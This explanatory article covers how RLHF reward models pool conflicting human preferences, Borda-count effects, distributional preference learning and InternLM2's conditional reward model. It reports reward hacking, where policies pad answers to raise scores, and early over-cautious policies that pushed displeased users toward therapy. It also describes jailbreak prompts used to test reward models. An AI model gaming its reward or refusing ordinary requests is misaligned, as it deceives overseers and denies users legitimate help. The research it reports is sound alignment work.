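# Context-conditioned reward models for conflicting human preferences in RLHF

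## How does RLHF turn human comparisons into a reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human preferences to train a language model. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, on many thousands of these choices so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process, which also includes imitation of example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which programs check solutions to mathematics or coding problems.

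Human comparisons remain useful when no program can check a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data.

The comparisons contradict each other. One reader likes a detailed answer and another finds the same answer too long. An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent both readers' preferences. A context-conditioned reward model also takes a context as input, such as the criterion for judging, the situation or the person judging. The same answer can then score well in one context and badly in another.

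### From a label to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a preference pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

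The training record contains only a prompt, two answers and a label. GPT-4's answer was more accurate, more cautious and much longer than the other one, and the label alone does not show which of these differences led to the preference.

To build the reward model, engineers usually take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in one that outputs a single number. Call the numbers for the two answers r₁ and r₂. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the link between scores and choices. It assumes that every option has some positive strength, and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of the score gives

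P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose GPT-4's answer scores 2.0 and Flan's scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick GPT-4's answer 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% as before, because only differences count. A reward model's raw score for a single answer therefore has no meaning by itself.

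Training consists of making the observed labels probable. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Each label changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a surprising label moves the scores almost three times as much as an expected one. Opposite labels on the same pair move the scores in opposite directions, and the scores settle on a compromise. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, citing earlier work, identify that compromise with the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by its average chance of beating the others.

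### From a score to a trained model

The language model, called the policy in reinforcement learning, now writes answers to a large set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In early RLHF that algorithm was usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each update.

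Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the reward normally includes a KL penalty:

total reward = reward model's score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Engineers estimate it by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio between each answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

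The penalty can be very small. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed under 100. The penalty was therefore usually less than 0.1 points, about enough to turn a 50% preference into 52.5%, and they remarked that it might be unnecessary. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include a penalty of this kind.

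In this basic version, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Online RLHF also collects judgements on the new policy's answers and trains the reward model on them.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if the people who set it up did not want it, a problem called reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to the gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy used in its place. The two usually agree on answers like those the annotators saw, but strong optimisation moves the policy towards different answers, where the proxy has little data behind it.

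Overoptimisation is the measured form of the same failure. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality first improves and then falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may score well on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of quality.

Length is the standard example. Longer answers often contain more of what a reader wanted, so a reward model can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality, and the policy can then raise its score by padding. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model. Either the longer answers were better, or the evaluation shared the reward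 model's bias toward length. Extra length counts as hacking only when it exceeds what readers want.

Detecting overoptimisation requires a measure of quality other than the reward model being optimised. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem because, as they pointed out, the two reward models may share faults. If annotators in both halves preferred longer responses, both models would score padding highly and their scores would still agree.

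### How often people agree

Pitis and colleagues say that annotators in older studies agreed on roughly 65% of two-way choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair of answers, about 77% of people would have chosen the more popular answer.

Newer figures fall on both sides of that number. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The comparisons were hard because the team had kept only the two best reports for each query. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in conversation, agreement among three raters averaged just 57.6%, and one pair agreed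 less than half the time. With only three raters, this is weak evidence about people in general, but it fits the pattern that agreement depends heavily on the task.

Some published datasets show far higher agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, but also filtering. They kept the three annotations per pair that agreed best and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.389 on the same statistic for the unfiltered annotations of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series. Some of the discarded labels record real differences in what people wanted, so filtering removes information that is useful for studying context.

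### Four kinds of contradictory label

Labels can contradict each other because an annotator made a mistake, annotators applied different criteria, annotators had different tastes, or the prompt did not fully specify the situation. These causes overlap in practice, but they call for different remedies.

Mistakes include slips, fatigue and choices made more or less at random. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. The sample was only 75 comparisons, but the figure is close to the rate at which two strangers agree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference at all, because people will answer a question even when they have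 no opinion on it.

Context cannot recover a preference that an annotator never had, but knowing who the annotator was can still help a little. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a reliability factor β, giving σ(β(r₁ − r₂)). When β is near zero, the model predicts an annotator's labels as nearly random, and training can largely ignore them. But a positive β never reverses the order of two answers, so it can describe a careless annotator but not one with different tastes. Mistakes that all annotators make are worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. If all the annotators prefer the same fluent but wrong answer, their labels agree and there is no contradiction to detect.

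Conflicting labels are easiest to resolve with context when they come from different criteria. For example, one annotator might judge accuracy and another tone, or the same person might judge each on a different day. If the dataset records the criterion, the reward model can take it as an input, and the two labels no longer conflict.

Context can also account for differences between people if the reward model is given some information about each person, such as a profile or earlier choices. The model can then rank answers separately for each person. These rankings still don't determine whose preferences should take priority when everyone must receive the same answer.

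The last kind of conflict comes from prompts that give too little context. Pitis and colleagues note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. Annotators with the same values may disagree because they imagine different users. Stating the context would resolve the conflict, but someone has to supply it, and the original annotators usually did not write down what they had imagined.

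Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, then read samples of the conflicts and coded the likely causes. The columns below need not add up to 100% because a disagreement can have several causes and some smaller categories are left out.

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
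|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference, not annotator error. That is encouraging for context-conditioning, but the method is biased toward that conclusion. The "errors" in the table are errors in the answers, which annotators missed or weighed differently. A later reader can't detect an annotator's careless click from the text. The team also excluded pairs on which every annotator had only a slight preference or none, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that slight preferences were the unstable ones. The evidence suggests that strong disagreements mostly have reasons behind them and that weak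 ones contain a lot of noise.

### HH-RLHF, a dataset with two criteria

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless"), a set of comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, is a good running example because it deliberately includes conflicting preferences. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* reply, so training has to treat the rejected reply as the better one. The base set has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added mostly helpfulness data.

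The instructions left the crowdworkers to interpret both words, and the team did not filter workers by agreement. Anthropic's researchers later agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample, so the data contain ordinary disagreement as well as the planned kind.

The two criteria conflict by design. For example, "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone who wants help with an essay but a good reply to someone who wants help robbing a bank. Reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, which means they tended to pick the answer that was worse by that other criterion.

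Many early policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues blamed too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well on hostile prompts. The data also contained little information about what an excellent reply to a hostile request looks like, because crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

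Reward models trained on both halves together learned to prefer help in some conversations and polite refusal in others, even though no input named the criterion. They could probably infer it from the conversation, since a request for a robbery plan is easy to distinguish from a request for an essay. When neither the prompt nor any other input indicates which criterion the annotator used, the criterion is a hidden context, which affects the label but is not available to the reward model.

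## What happens when contradictory labels are pooled into one score?

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, even when annotators disagree about it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that score represents. They write the value of an answer as u(a, z), where a is the answer together with its prompt and z is the hidden context, such as the annotator's criterion. The reward model receives only a, so it has to learn a single score û(a) from comparisons in which z varies.

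The variable z can also stand for random error. Adding a new random amount to each answer's value at every judgement gives a standard model of a noisy but unbiased judge. The theory therefore uses the same equations for careless clicks and real differences in taste, and doesn't distinguish between them.

### The college-grant example

One example is a chatbot that helps school students with university admissions. Some of its answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave the grant out. RLHF on the users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

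Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that leaving the grant out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it is worth −1 to the 80% of students who find it a distraction and +10 to the 20% who need it. The average value of including it is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so a designer who wanted the highest average would include it. But a label records only which answer won. If students always pick the answer they value more, 80% of the labels favour leaving the grant out. Bradley–Terry training reproduces that percentage with a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. Raising the benefit to the poorer students from 10 to 1,000 would not change a single label.

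Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency partly reflects how much they care. Suppose each student instead chooses randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula and that student's own values. The richer students then vote against the grant information only 73% of the time, while the poorer ones almost always vote for it. In the pooled data, 58% of votes are against it. The score difference falls to 0.34, but the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher.

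### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are many possible answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to each answer.

Training settles when no small change to any score would reduce the loss. For each answer a, that condition is

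average over c of σ(û(a) − û(c)) = average over c of P(a beats c).

The left side is the model's predicted win rate for a, and the right side is its win rate in the data, which is the Borda count. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) finish the argument briefly by observing that the left side is the same increasing function of its score for every answer, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. They trace the equation back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that all the choices came from one set of true scores, an assumption that the newer result drops.

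The Borda count can also be described as ranking all the answers by value within each context, then averaging each answer's percentile over contexts. This loses information about how strongly someone feels, which matters only if it moves an answer past another one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be a good thing, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences in a population could be dangerous.

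They tested the theorem on artificial data in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was the number itself. From 0.8 up, it was either double the number or zero, with equal probability. Average value therefore rises steadily throughout, but the Borda count drops from about 0.90 to 0.45 at the threshold, because options above it lose nearly every comparison half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

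A reward model for language is a single network, so it cannot score each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function linear in fixed features cannot implement the Borda count in general. Halpern and colleagues describe a worse failure, in which such a function can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. For real systems, the Borda count is an approximation, and nobody knows in advance how large its error will be.

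### When pooling preserves the average

Pooling does not harm the ranking under one fairly strict condition. Each answer's value can be written as its average plus a deviation that depends on the hidden context. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and small differences between them can occur in either direction, the learned scores rank answers by average value. Of two answers, the one with the higher average then beats any third answer at least as often as the other does, and beats the other more than half the time, so its Borda count must be higher.

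Random error can satisfy this condition, but the grant example does not, because the value of leaving the grant out never varies, while the value of including it deviates by −2.2 for most students and +8.8 for the rest. Even annotator error may not satisfy the condition in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

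Agreement between the majority and the average is not enough either. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three answers:

| Answer | Value to annotators | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

A has the highest average and wins a majority against both B and C. Training still puts B first, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

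### What comparisons cannot identify

No algorithm can always rank answers by their average value using only pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two answers, one worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the other answer is worth +3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of +1. In another, it is worth +1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations produce labels that split 50–50, so any algorithm that turns labels into scores must give both the same ranking and get at least one wrong.

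That proof relies on people always choosing the answer they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous model of noisy choice. The grant example shows why noise does not help enough. In the original population, students vote against the information 58% of the time, though including it raises average value by 1.2. If every student instead disliked the information by 0.34, the vote would be the same, but including it would lower average value by 0.34.

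Linking labels from the same person can distinguish these populations. If each student judged two such pairs, 43% of the original population would vote against the grant both times, compared with 34% of the uniform one. Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences. Many datasets could include these links with little effort, since they require only an anonymous identifier for each annotator.

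In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility pooling can lose in the worst case. They define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, and this limit is about 2.5. For any method, some population would therefore get only about 40% of the average utility it could have had.

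Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its distortion is at least about β for large β, and can grow exponentially when training must keep the policy close to a reference model. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a policy to win comparisons against every rival policy, without using a single score. It achieves a distortion of β/2 even with that constraint.

Typical losses may be much smaller than those in the worst-case proofs. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated kinds of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average. Training only on labels that all three kinds of user agreed on raised this to 93.9%. This is a mild test, since the simulated users differed only in the length they preferred.

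### The choice of answers to compare

The Borda count averages over rivals, so it depends on which rivals are in the dataset. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first although most people's favourite is blue. Without green, which everyone ranks below red, blue would beat red by three votes to two.

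Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test how often this matters. They estimated how much different political groups valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option changed for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

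In RLHF, the answers that a response is compared against are usually samples from a language model. If the model keeps writing the same answer in slightly different words, that answer appears in more comparisons and the scores shift, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but it requires someone to decide which answers count as similar.

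The Borda count also favours compromise, so an answer that few people mind can beat one that many people love. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, an equally large group strongly prefers short ones, and a third group slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count, even though long and short summaries have a higher average value.

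Developers can choose a different voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many teams reduce several labels on a pair to the majority choice before training. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and would put blue first. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that approximate Copeland and another majority-based rule, Kemeny. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that ordinary RLHF respects pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda result therefore depends on how a team collects and prepares its labels. With only two answers, however, all of these alternatives follow the 80%, so the grant information still loses.

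### The incentive to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to lie. In the colour example, suppose two of the three people who like blue best falsely claim to prefer green to red. Red drops to 5 wins and green rises to 4, so blue, still at 6, now comes first. The two people get their favourite by lying about a pair that does not include it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply.

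In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that annotators who try to steer the final policy can manipulate two existing methods designed for diverse preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest annotator can, in the worst case, make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

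With k annotators, any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport preferences can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median, so that exaggerating an already extreme position has little effect. This method is approximately safe from manipulation under extra assumptions about the data and the available policies.

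*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two fully strategyproof rules. One holds a vote on each question and counts only the direction of each person's preference. The other picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Exaggeration achieves nothing under either rule because neither uses the strength of a preference. But the grant example requires a rule that accounts for strength. A majority vote would leave the grant out again, and a randomly chosen student would include it one time in five.

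These papers prove that an incentive exists but do not measure how often annotators act on it. A paid annotator who supplies a few hundred labels out of tens of thousands has little influence and does not know how the others voted. The danger is greater when an organised group supplies a large share of the feedback.

### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect hidden context without recording it. Distributional preference learning (DPL) trains the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the score as normally distributed. The predicted chance that a beats b is then

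Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1.

The spread comes from the pattern of wins and losses. An answer that often loses to weak rivals but also often beats strong ones fits a wide distribution better than a narrow one. More data would not remove the spread, because the spread represents disagreement among the labels, not a shortage of them.

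To summarise a whole dataset, they adapt r², a standard statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer's distribution).

In this model, an r² of 0.53 means that the prompt and answer explain 53% of the variation in value and hidden context explains the other 47%. That split depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method based on minimising an average loss can reliably estimate, from anonymous labels alone, how much users differ. Random errors also widen the distributions, so careless annotation could be the cause of a low r².

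### The HH-RLHF experiment

The main test used HH-RLHF. To stop reward models from inferring the criterion from the prompt, the team used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, which made the conflict stronger than in the original dataset. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, as the reward model. The safety test had 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe answer, and the team counted how often the reward model scored the unsafe answer higher. They also measured how often the model agreed with annotators about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

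| Reward model | Training labels | Unsafe answer preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

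The model trained on harmlessness labels almost always scored the safe answer higher but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. Pooling the labels recovered most of the helpfulness accuracy, but the pooled model scored the unsafe answer higher in a quarter of cases.

DPL alone made safety slightly worse. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which uses the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution instead of the mean. One test prompt asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The unsafe answer had a higher mean than the safe one, but its scores were more spread out because it was both helpful and harmful, so its 1st percentile was lower. Across the test set, the risk-averse categorical model scored about 25 unsafe answers above the safe alternatives, compared with about 47 for the standard model.

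Risk aversion works here because the divisive answers are the dangerous ones. It would fail in the grant example, where the low end of the distribution is −1 for including the grant and 0 for leaving it out. A risk-averse score would therefore favor leaving the grant out, even for the students who need the information.

The r² values fell when the team combined the criteria, as the theory predicts. In the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An r² value is hard to interpret on its own, since 0.53 was the result for both criteria together in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other. Comparisons make sense only within one version of the method.

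These 2023 results come from one small model. The team tested only how reward models ranked existing answers. It did not train a policy against those reward models, so it could not test whether a policy would find new unsafe answers that still got a high risk-averse score.

### A later test on human disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to compare the 2023 mean-and-variance method with ordinary Bradley–Terry models. The mean-and-variance method predicted individual annotators' choices correctly 53.3% of the time on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65–68% for the Bradley–Terry models.

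They then tested whether the models could tell divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random divisive pair as more divisive than a random agreed one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. These models gave one answer a clear lead whether or not people agreed, even after training on every individual label. The 2023 method did a little better than chance, at 0.549 and 0.573.

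A revised version distinguished slight from strong preferences, included ties, and allowed for people's tendency to give similar answers similar scores. Accuracy rose to 66.4% and 68.4%, matching ordinary reward models, and AUROC rose to 0.615 and 0.582. The best detector on HelpSteer2 predicted the full spread of annotators' ratings from 1 to 5 and reached an AUROC of 0.648. Detection may have been so much harder because these datasets mix many smaller conflicts, whereas HH-RLHF had one large conflict that the experimenters had deliberately strengthened. Even at 0.648, a filter for divisive pairs would miss many of them and remove many pairs on which people agreed.

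## How can one reward model hold opposing preferences?

Pooling fails when the value of an answer depends on context that the reward model does not receive. The most direct remedy is to supply that context. Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners did this while training InternLM2, a family of open language models with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. They call the result a conditional reward model (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *InternLM2 Technical Report*). It receives a system prompt, a text before the conversation that tells it which kind of preference to apply. Different domains, such as dialogue, poetry and coding, get different prompts.

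### One pair with opposite labels

Take a request for help with a bank robbery. Answer A gives a plan and answer B refuses. An annotator who judges helpfulness prefers A, and one who judges harmlessness prefers B. If d is A's score minus B's, the Bradley–Terry loss on the two labels together is

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d).

At d = 3 the loss is 0.05 on one label and 3.05 on the other, an average of 1.55. At d = 1 the average is 0.81. The average is lowest at d = 0, where the model gives each answer a 50% chance and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, per label. A bigger network or longer training cannot reduce this minimum, because the two labels have identical inputs.

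A conditioned model can learn a separate reward difference, d, for each context. If d = 3 under a helpfulness prompt and d = −3 under a harmlessness prompt, the loss is 0.05 on each label, and widening these differences brings it closer to zero. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) uses the same principle with a more detailed context, a list of which answer won on each criterion.

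Conditioning resolves only the conflicts that the context explains. Two annotators may both judge helpfulness and still disagree because one of them likes long answers. Their labels are paired with the same prompt, so the model again learns a compromise between them.

Real datasets seldom contain the same pair with both labels, but similar pairs can have a similar effect. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF without any context, each on helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both. Even when a model trained on both ranked answers correctly, its scores were closer to zero than those of models trained on one type of label.

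They also looked for the neurons most active on each kind of data. Nearly half of the neurons they linked to one criterion were also linked to the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a mixed model pushed its behaviour in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist. The two criteria seem to compete for the same parts of the network. A context input might let the network use those parts differently for each criterion, but the study did not include conditioned models.

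One of their headline figures exaggerates the damage. Of the test items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on safety tests. But if two specialists always made opposite choices, one of them would be right on every item, and the mixed models would be compared with a perfect score that neither specialist reached alone. On the easier items of AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, the mixed models scored 88% and the helpfulness specialists 87%.

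### Building the conditional reward model

Cai and colleagues built their reward model from InternLM2's chat model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the chat model learned to imitate example answers from 10 million pairs of instructions and responses. They wanted the reward model to inherit the chat model's ability to follow instructions, so that it could adjust its scoring to a system prompt.

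The input consists of the system prompt, the user's query, the answer and a special end token. The output at the end token is the score. In this type of network, each token's computation can use only the tokens before it, so only the end token has access to the whole input. A system prompt at the start can affect how the network processes everything after it.

The training data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output. According to the model card InternLM released with the model, people labelled some of the pairs and AI systems generated others. Each pair needs only a domain label in addition to the usual preference label, and the domain is easy to record because most datasets already cover a single kind of task.

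### A loss that favours difficult pairs

With 2.4 million pairs, many are easy, and a reward model can overfit by becoming ever more confident about them. Cai and colleagues therefore used a focal ranking loss, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly:

loss = −(1 − 2 × max(0, P − ½))^γ × log P.

P is the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice, and γ, which is set to 2, controls how quickly the weight falls as P rises above one half.

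| P | Ordinary loss | Weight | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 1 | 1.20 |

Under the ordinary loss, the pair at 0.3 contributes about 11 times as much loss as the pair at 0.9. Under the focal loss, it contributes nearly 300 times as much. This focuses training on difficult pairs, but it also gives more influence to mislabelled pairs, because they look difficult too.

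The focal loss also changes how the model handles contradictory labels. For one pair with two opposite labels, the loss is lowest when the model gives either answer a probability of about 0.61, instead of splitting evenly, with an average loss of 0.62 per label. A model without context would therefore lean towards one answer, and the labels do not determine which. If the labels split 80–20, as in the college-grant example, the best prediction is about 74% instead of 80%. The proof that pooled scores follow the Borda count relied on predicted win rates matching the data, so it does not apply exactly to this loss. A system prompt that separates the labels avoids the problem for the conflicts it explains.

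### Keeping scores between −5 and 5

Because the ranking loss does not fix the level of the scores, their range can vary from one reward model to the next, and engineers would have to adjust the settings of PPO each time. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues added a penalty on each score x:

penalty = −(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x)).

The total loss is the ranking loss plus 0.02 times the penalty. The penalty is lowest at a score of 0 and rises to infinity at −5 and 5, but it rises only slightly over most of that range. Compared with a score of 0, a score of 4 adds 0.02 to the total loss and a score of 4.99 adds 0.11.

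The limits still allow strong preferences, since a difference of nearly 10 corresponds to a predicted probability above 99.99%. In an example from InternLM's model card, a user asks the 20-billion-parameter model for its name. An introduction scores 0.77 and "I have no idea" scores −2.22. The difference of 2.99 corresponds to a predicted probability of 95% that people prefer the introduction.

Scores from different domains are not comparable just because they share a range. A poem that scores 2 under the poetry prompt is not necessarily as good as a proof that scores 2 under the mathematics prompt, because no annotator compared a poem with a proof.

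### Only the reward model receives the prompt

InternLM2's PPO stage uses four networks of equal size: the policy, the frozen reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. Only the reward model receives a system prompt for the query's domain. After the policy answers a query, the team puts this prompt before the query and answer and gives the combined text to the reward model.

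This limits what the method can do. If c(x) is the system prompt chosen for query x, the reward for answer y is

r(c(x), x, y),

which depends only on the query and the answer. For the policy, training with this reward is the same as training with an ordinary reward model that has learned a different standard for each domain. The policy has to infer the standard from the query. It can learn that a request for code calls for correctness and a request for a poem calls for something else. But if two users send the same query, the policy has no way to give one a cautious answer and the other a detailed one.

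The method therefore sorts queries by domain and does not adapt to individuals. An unconditioned reward model could in principle learn the same rewards, because it could also infer the domain from the query. The system prompt makes that inference unnecessary, which may make training easier.

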